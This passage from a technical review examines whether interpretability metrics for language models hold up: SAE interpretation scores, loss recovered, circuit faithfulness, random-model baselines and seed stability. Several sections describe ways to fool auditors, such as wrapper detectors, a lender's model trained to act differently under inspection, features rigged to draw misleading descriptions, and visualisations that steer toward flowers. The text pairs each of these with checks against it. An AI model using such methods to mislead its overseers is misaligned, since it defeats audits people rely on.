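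How an evaluator combines scores also matters, because an average can hide a very poor result on one metric. Schuff and colleagues suggest giving first place to every system that no other system beats on one score without doing worse on another, then removing those systems and repeating the process for second place. This method needs no weights, but they acknowledge that a system can reach first place by excelling on a single metric. With many metrics and few systems, nearly every system may share first place. When they applied the method to human ratings of 15 question-answering systems, eight came first, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences.

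Hidden test data prevent entrants from memorising the answers, but entrants can still see the scoring formula. Schuff and colleagues found a weakening link between scores and human ratings on the HotpotQA leaderboard, even though its test set wasn't public. An evaluator can also vary the test, for example by removing 5 or 30 percent of the words instead of 10, or by replacing words instead of removing them. A detector trained on one pattern may then fail, but an attacker who expects this can train it on many patterns.

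Evaluators can also score random highlights on every submitted model, which takes little extra effort. If the random highlights score as well as the real explanation, the evaluator should reject the explanation's score. Passing this check doesn't rule out a wrapper, because a more careful attacker could train the detector to recognise random highlights and leave the model's confidence on them unchanged.

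Anyone who only wants to rank explainers can get stronger protection by choosing the models and letting entrants submit only explainers. This rules out wrappers, but not explanations that encode the prediction. An auditor examining a lender can't substitute another model, because the lender's own model is under suspicion. Access to the code would help, since a second network that inspects every input is hard to justify, but a lender could train a single network to behave both ways. The auditor would then still need to compare decisions about similar real applicants.

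## Do metrics for features and circuits inside language models pass the same tests?

An auditor who can read a model's code usually has its weights too, and can look for explanations inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this with language models by describing what the internal parts respond to and how they work together. Their metrics look different from comprehensiveness or AXE but can fail in similar ways.

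### How researchers score features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, *h*. A single number in the list may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands:

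$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}) \qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

Here *z* holds the strength of every feature, nearly all of them zero, and each column of *W*_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. The standard training objective, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives it, is

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. A common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps only the *k* strongest features instead.

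A reconstruction with a small error can still lose something the model needs. Researchers therefore also run the model with *ĥ* in place of *h* and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Suppose its loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros in place of *h*. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2, about 3 percent of the 7.0 that the zeros add, so it recovers 97 percent of the loss.

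To find out what a feature stands for, a language model reads texts that activate it strongly and describes what they have in common. A language model that sees only the description then predicts where the feature will be active in other texts, and the automated interpretation score measures how often these predictions are right. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the procedure to single neurons. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and used it to classify 20 new texts, ten of which activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.50. The neurons of a small ordinary model scored 0.565, and those of a model built to use few neurons at a time scored 0.866.

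*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the score. The ROC area in the table is the chance that an active example gets a higher rating than an inactive one.

| Version | Task of the scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on each token | Correlation, 0 by chance |
| Detection | Pick out the texts that activate the feature | ROC area, 0.5 by chance |
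| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | ROC area, 0.5 by chance |
| Purity | Rate how well each text fits the description | Average precision of the feature's strength |

A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and sometimes of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The most studied example concerns sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". To score a circuit, the evaluator disables everything outside it and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name survives:

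$$\text{faithfulness}=100\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{model}}}$$

Here Δ measures that preference as the raw score (logit) of the right name minus that of the wrong one. If Δ is 3.0 for the full model and 2.4 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 80 percent.

### Definitions that permit different code

Metrics for features also have computation problems. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes its automated interpretation score as an average precision, but its formula computes accuracy, the share of texts that the judge classifies correctly. If one text in ten activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" has an accuracy of 0.90, while a judge that ranks a large set of texts at random has an average precision of about 0.10. A score of 0.85 would therefore be excellent as an average precision, but as an accuracy it would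 be lower than the score of the judge that always answers "inactive".

Loss recovered has a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the increase in loss from using the reconstruction divided by the increase from using zeros. In the example, that gives 0.03 rather than 0.97. Loss recovered should be high when little is lost, so the code presumably subtracts the ratio from 1.

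Some scores are perfect by construction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes replacement models, in which sparse features replace the layers that process each token separately. With the features alone, the replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts. When researchers analyse a single prompt, they freeze the original model's attention patterns and normalisation and add a correction for whatever the features missed, which makes the match exact. For an internal value of 3.0, the correction is 1.0 if the features supply 2.0, and 2.5 if they supply 0.5. The total is right either way, so only the size of the corrections is evidence about the features.

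### High scores for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues applied the idea behind the randomisation test for heatmaps to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of the originals;
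- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared.

For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 randomly chosen features and predicted their activity. The main measure was fuzzing. The control scored near chance, as it should. But the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. Detection scores and reconstruction metrics showed broadly similar results.

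One feature in the untrained model suggests why. It was active on the word "papers" and was described that way. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a direction for "papers" even though the network has learned nothing about the word. The control removes this consistency by giving the network a different vector for "papers" every time.

The description of the "papers" feature is accurate, so neither the SAE nor the metric failed on that feature. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned, because text has regularities of its own that survive passing through a random network, much as the shape of a handwritten digit did in Yona and Greenfeld's criticism of the heatmap test.

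Heap and colleagues used a second measure that did separate the models, the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature. Entropy is 0 if a feature responds to one token and ln 4, or 1.39, if it responds equally to four. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, and some features that responded to many different tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, features with high entropy tended to have poor descriptions. Entropy alone would be a bad metric, though, because the control had the highest entropy.

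Heap and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of models on one collection of text, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The gap between trained and random models was also wider at the smallest model sizes. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Later studies have looked for scores that pass the test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features directly from a model's dimensions, without training an SAE, and repeats the whole search on random models. "Found" in the table means that a feature reached 0.75.

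| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Features found, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random models still score well above 0.50, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random weights. This doesn't refute Heap and colleagues, because the method and score are different and the random models came from a single seed. But it gives users a baseline. On Mistral, for example, a score of 0.70 is barely above what random weights produce.

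Another response is to measure effects on the model's answers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features that seem to stand for one concept, such as a particular US state, and tests whether intervening on them changes the model's answer. It then does the same with a random group that has the same number of features from the same layers. If both groups change the answer equally often, the concept labels are no better than random selection at identifying features that affect the answer.

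### Would the same feature get the same score again?

The random-model test compares averages over many features. People who use SAEs often pick out individual features, so the score of each one has to be repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored about 250 features at a time after changing one part of the procedure, and measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

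The numerator is the variance between features, and *σ*²_within is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. If these are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. They count anything below 0.50 as poor. The table shows results for Apertus-8B, the larger of their two language models.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
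| The random draw of examples | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| The wording of the description | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Drawing new examples from the same texts was enough to remove nearly all the consistency. (A ratio of variances can't be negative, but its estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true value is about zero.) Switching between two general collections of web text changed which ten features had the best simulation scores, and the two lists overlapped less than random ones would. Two random lists of ten from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. Rewording the descriptions kept about nine of the ten on the list.

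Fuzzing, the score that Heap and colleagues mainly reported, was poor in every row. This matters less for their result because they compared averages. If one feature's score varies by 0.15 from run to run, the average of 100 features varies by only about 0.015. Their detection scores were also consistent with the result.

The same arithmetic qualifies van der Ben and colleagues' main conclusion. They found that choices in the scoring procedure accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did, and they warn that comparing two types on one collection of texts and one random draw can't show which is better. For simulation on the smaller language model, Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. But those figures are for single scores, and the noise from random draws mostly cancels in an average. The largest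 gap between two types of SAE was 0.44 standard deviations. With about 250 features of each type, the standard error is roughly 0.09, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The collection of texts is a more serious problem because it also changes the averages. Mean simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. The 0.44 gap also nearly disappeared when explanations were scored by fuzzing instead of simulation.

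### Circuit scores depend on how the evaluator disables the rest

Removing a component has the same problem as removing a word, because the evaluator has to put something in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices an evaluator makes: how finely to divide the model, whether to disable components or the connections between them, what value to insert, at which tokens, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

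A made-up example shows how much the inserted value can matter. Suppose the model's preference for "Mary" is 3.0. The circuit contributes 2.0, and a component outside the circuit contributes the other 1.0, which is about what it contributes on every prompt.

| What replaces the outside component's output | Its contribution | Circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 67% |
| Its average over many prompts | 1.0 | 100% |
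| Its value on one altered prompt | 0.4 | 80% |

Replacing activations with their average removes only what varies between prompts, so it tests whether the circuit explains the difference that the names make. Replacing them with zero also removes what stays constant, and may push the model into a state it doesn't normally reach. Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Readers therefore can't tell from "80 percent faithful" alone exactly what task the circuit was tested on.

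They tested circuits that earlier researchers had found, including the one for John and Mary, and reported that the scores were highly sensitive to such choices. In a later, independent study, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran several versions of a circuit search on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On the John and Mary task, two versions returned the same six connections, but one circuit's output differed from the full model's on 69 percent of prompts and the other's on 82 percent. Since the circuits were identical, the difference presumably came from what each version inserted in place of the other components.

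The choice between disabling the circuit and disabling everything else matters most when the model has redundant components. If either of two components can produce "Mary" alone, a circuit containing only one of them passes the test that disables everything else, because the model still produces "Mary". It fails the test that disables the circuit, because the other component still produces "Mary". The film review with both "superb" and "wonderful" caused the same conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

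### The dormant pathway

Some researchers look for a single direction in *h* that carries a piece of information, such as which name comes first. They test it by patching, which means running the model on one prompt, replacing the part of *h* along that direction with its value from another prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that the answer can change even if the model never uses that direction for the task.

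In this example, a layer has two internal values, *u* and *w*, whose effect on the answer is 10*w*. *u* is 4 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, while *w* is 0 on both. So *u* is disconnected, meaning it varies but has no effect, and *w* is dormant, meaning it would have an effect if it varied but never does. The table shows what happens when the evaluator patches values from prompt A into prompt B.

| What the evaluator patches | New *u* | New *w* | Change in the answer |
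|---|---|---|---|
| *u* only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *w* only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole layer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The direction halfway between *u* and *w* | 2 | 2 | 20 |

In the last row, the difference of 4 in *u* is split between the two values, which pushes *w* to 2. The patch switches on a pathway that neither prompt uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that, on the John and Mary task, patching a direction of this kind reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it, by 8 percent.

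Two safeguards fail here. The first rejects unnaturally large patches, but this patch has a length of 2.8, less than the natural difference of 4 between the prompts. The second, which Barez and colleagues list as the test of necessity, removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour disappears. On prompt A, removing the halfway direction leaves *u* at 2 and *w* at −2 and changes the answer by −20, so the direction looks necessary even though the layer contributes nothing.

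Comparing the effect with that of patching the whole layer exposes the problem in this example, but the test isn't always reliable. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. This can happen with a genuine direction when another part of the layer counteracts it. If one part changes the answer by +5 and another by −4, the whole layer changes it by +1. A better check is to measure how much each part of the direction varies between ordinary prompts, and to distrust an effect that runs through a part that never varies.

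Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. That depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer the model may not care that the pathway is normally dormant, because the intervention does change the answer. But the test doesn't support the claim that the model normally uses the direction to choose between "John" and "Mary". People who infer this from the score are making a mistake, even though the patching software is correct.

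### Training the SAE again

SAEs can also change when they are retrained. Unlike retraining a classifier, retraining an SAE replaces only the explainer and leaves the language model exactly the same. Variation between SAE seeds is therefore a kind of repeat-run variation.

Comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their features, which come in no particular order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it, and the paper pairs features separately by each. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and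 its similarity to that partner is at least 0.7 for both directions.

Here is a small constructed case, for the writing directions only:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The pairing with the highest total similarity, 1.95, matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Only the first pair reaches 0.7, so one feature in three counts as shared. If each feature in A were matched to its nearest neighbour in B instead, A2 would also match B1, and two in three would count. The average similarity of the one-to-one pairs is 0.65. All three figures describe the same two SAEs, and papers differ in which figure they report.

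Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The two shared only 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, only 30 percent were shared. Even in a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 percent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Features that recurred in more SAEs tended to have better descriptions, but some that didn't recur had very good ones. One feature for words typical of legal disclaimers had a detection score of 0.91, although its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A high interpretation score therefore doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would find the same feature.

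Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report the average similarity of the pairs,

$$\text{MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

where *M* is a one-to-one pairing of the *n* features. With TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, it came to about 0.80. That doesn't mean that 80 percent of the features recurred. But their figures also show that 83 percent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Together with the average, this implies that between about 48 and 83 percent would reach Paulo and Belrose's threshold on the writing direction, so the difference in measures doesn't explain the whole gap from 42 percent.

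The settings probably explain much of the rest. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent one. Their SAEs also had half as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more. The two teams still disagree about which type is more stable, with TopK ahead in one study and SAEs with the ordinary penalty ahead in the other.

Features that fired more often were more consistent in Song and colleagues' data. The rarest, active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.514, compared with 0.964 for the most frequent. This matters for safety work because the relevant feature may rarely fire.

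An SAE can recover the true features well and still learn different features from one training run to the next. Song and colleagues made synthetic data from 80 known features and gave the SAE room for 160. The learned features matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the spare capacity let each run represent the same true features differently.

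In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how likely each feature is to recur. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar feature. On average, about 75 percent did, but most features fell into two groups. Many recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

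Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the unstable ones being active less often. The word "substring" also appeared more often in descriptions of unstable features (38.9 percent) than in those of stable ones (11.3 percent).

Unstable features may also lie in a region that is itself stable. Suppose one SAE learns the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3. No feature in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none recurs at a threshold of 0.7, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in real SAEs. The unstable features occupied a region that recurred from seed to seed, while the individual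 directions inside it did not. A claim about the region may therefore hold after retraining even when a claim about one feature in it fails.

Barez and colleagues write in their review that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across seeds, and they recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error. Because the share ranges from 30 to 75 percent, a stability figure means little without the matching rule, the threshold and the size of the SAE. Fixing the seed does not solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

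### Finding the circuit again

Circuit searches vary for a different reason. They estimate the importance of each connection from a sample of prompts. For one connection *e* and one prompt *x*, the exact importance is

$$S(e,x)=Y\big(x,M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big)$$

where *Y* measures the model's behaviour, *M*ₑ(*x*) is the signal that normally passes through the connection and *M*ₑ(*x*_corr) is the signal from an altered prompt. The search averages these scores over the prompts and keeps the most important connections. Exact scores take a great deal of computing, so most searches use the gradient to approximate them.

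Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2, even the exact score of a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. When the score was approximated, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but when a cut-off decides which connections are included, a small difference in average score can still change the circuit. Suppose two connections have true averages of 0.50 and 0.48, both with a standard deviation of 0.50, and the circuit has room for only one. With 100 independent prompts for each, the search would choose the wrong one about 39 percent of the time.

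To measure the effect on whole circuits, they resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. The overlap between two circuits' connections, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, which two circuits of 20 connections each would reach only if they shared at least 18.

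Overlap was higher for entirely new prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. These results are hard to reconcile with the sampling theory, because fresh samples of the same size should vary about as much as resampled ones. The averages for paraphrasing leave out one of the three tasks.

Different search settings could produce almost unrelated circuits that performed about equally well. On a task where the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, one version of the search returned 28 connections and another returned 10, with only three in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 percent of prompts. They form a small Rashomon set, since the faithfulness score gives no reason to choose one over the other.

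The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. In the Llama model that follows instructions, every circuit for these tasks disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. A search will unsurprisingly return different circuits when none of them works, so we can learn little from this about how stable a good circuit would be.

### Carrying explanations over to a new version

Companies usually fine-tune a language model to follow instructions before releasing it, and they may fine-tune it again every few months. An SAE or circuit from the base model would save a lot of work if it still applied after fine-tuning.

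Méloux and colleagues compared a base Llama model with its instruction-tuned version and found circuits about equally unstable in both. Instability here means how much circuits vary within each model. Two models could have equally unstable circuits and share none of them, so the result doesn't justify reusing the base model's circuit for the instruction-tuned version.

Crosscoders address the question more directly. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns one set of features for several sources of activations at once, with separate output directions for each source. Barez and colleagues describe its main use as following features across the layers of one model, and note that other researchers have used it to find features that two models share. If a feature has a strong output direction in the base model and almost none in the tuned one, it probably hasn't carried over. But a crosscoder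 also depends on its training, so it has the seed problem too.

An evaluator who already has an SAE for the old model can run it on the new model's activations. Suppose its reconstruction error is 0.10 on the old model and 0.12 on the new one, while an SAE trained on the new model gets 0.11. The old SAE then reconstructs the new activations almost as well as the new SAE does. But the old descriptions may no longer apply, because a feature can keep its direction while the model starts to use it for something else. The evaluator would have to rescore the descriptions on the new model and repeat any interventions. Comparisons between the models' features also have to account for variation between seeds. If 42 percent of features recur between two SAEs for the same model, finding 40 percent of the old SAE's features in an SAE for the new model is little evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

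The same comparison works for checkpoints saved during training, starting with the untrained model. The untrained model is worth including because Heap and colleagues found that a feature for "papers" can exist before training begins.

### Keeping the score and misleading the reader

An adversary can attack these explanations by changing the input, as with attributions. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work which found that SAE features are sensitive to small changes in the input. This can happen at the cut-off in a TopK SAE. Suppose the SAE keeps the two most active features, and a loan application activates "request for credit" at 5.00, "applicant's postcode" at 3.01 and "steady income" at 3.00. A slight change of wording that raises "steady income" to 3.02 replaces the postcode with income in the explanation. The model's decision need not change, because the SAE reads the model's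 activations without affecting them. A reviewer could catch this particular trick by also checking the features just below the cut-off.

Feature descriptions can also be manipulated. A language model usually writes them from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but the feature may activate weakly on something else. A lender could train its model so that a feature responds strongly to a few recipes and weakly to thousands of postcodes. The feature would then be described as "recipes". That description would score a perfect 1.00 on a test using ten of the texts that activate the feature most strongly and ten that don't activate it. If the evaluator instead drew the active texts at random and 95 percent of them were postcodes, the expected score would be 0.525, hardly better than guessing.

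The gap also appears without manipulation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that interpretation scores fell considerably when the test used only random pieces of text, rather than also including those that activated a feature most strongly. Sparse autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. An evaluator who suspects manipulation should therefore sample across the whole range of a feature's activity and read some of the weak cases.

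A developer who only wants a better average can get one more easily by favouring features that respond to a single token. These are easy to describe, so an SAE with more of them will tend to score higher while explaining less of what the model learned. This happened unintentionally with Heap and colleagues' random models. Publishing the entropy of the features and the score of a random model next to the average would reveal the problem. The developer could also repeat the scoring with new random draws and present the ten best-scoring features from a favourable draw. If van der Ben and colleagues' results are typical, most of those features would not be in the top ten in an independent draw.

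For image models, researchers often illustrate a feature with a picture instead of words. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the feature as active as possible. The final picture is nothing like a photograph, which gives a dishonest developer the same opportunity that artificial loan applicants gave the lender. Suppose a feature's activity is

$$\max\big(d(x),\;10\,s(x)\,p(x)\big)$$

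where *d* detects faces, *p* detects flowers, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* is 0 for photographs and 1 for synthetic images. On every photograph the feature is a face detector. But the program that draws the picture can reach 10 with flowers and only 1 with a face, so once its images count as synthetic, it has every incentive to draw flowers. A reviewer who looks only at the picture would conclude that the model ignores faces. The photographs that activate the feature most strongly would all show faces, and comparing them with the picture takes a few minutes.
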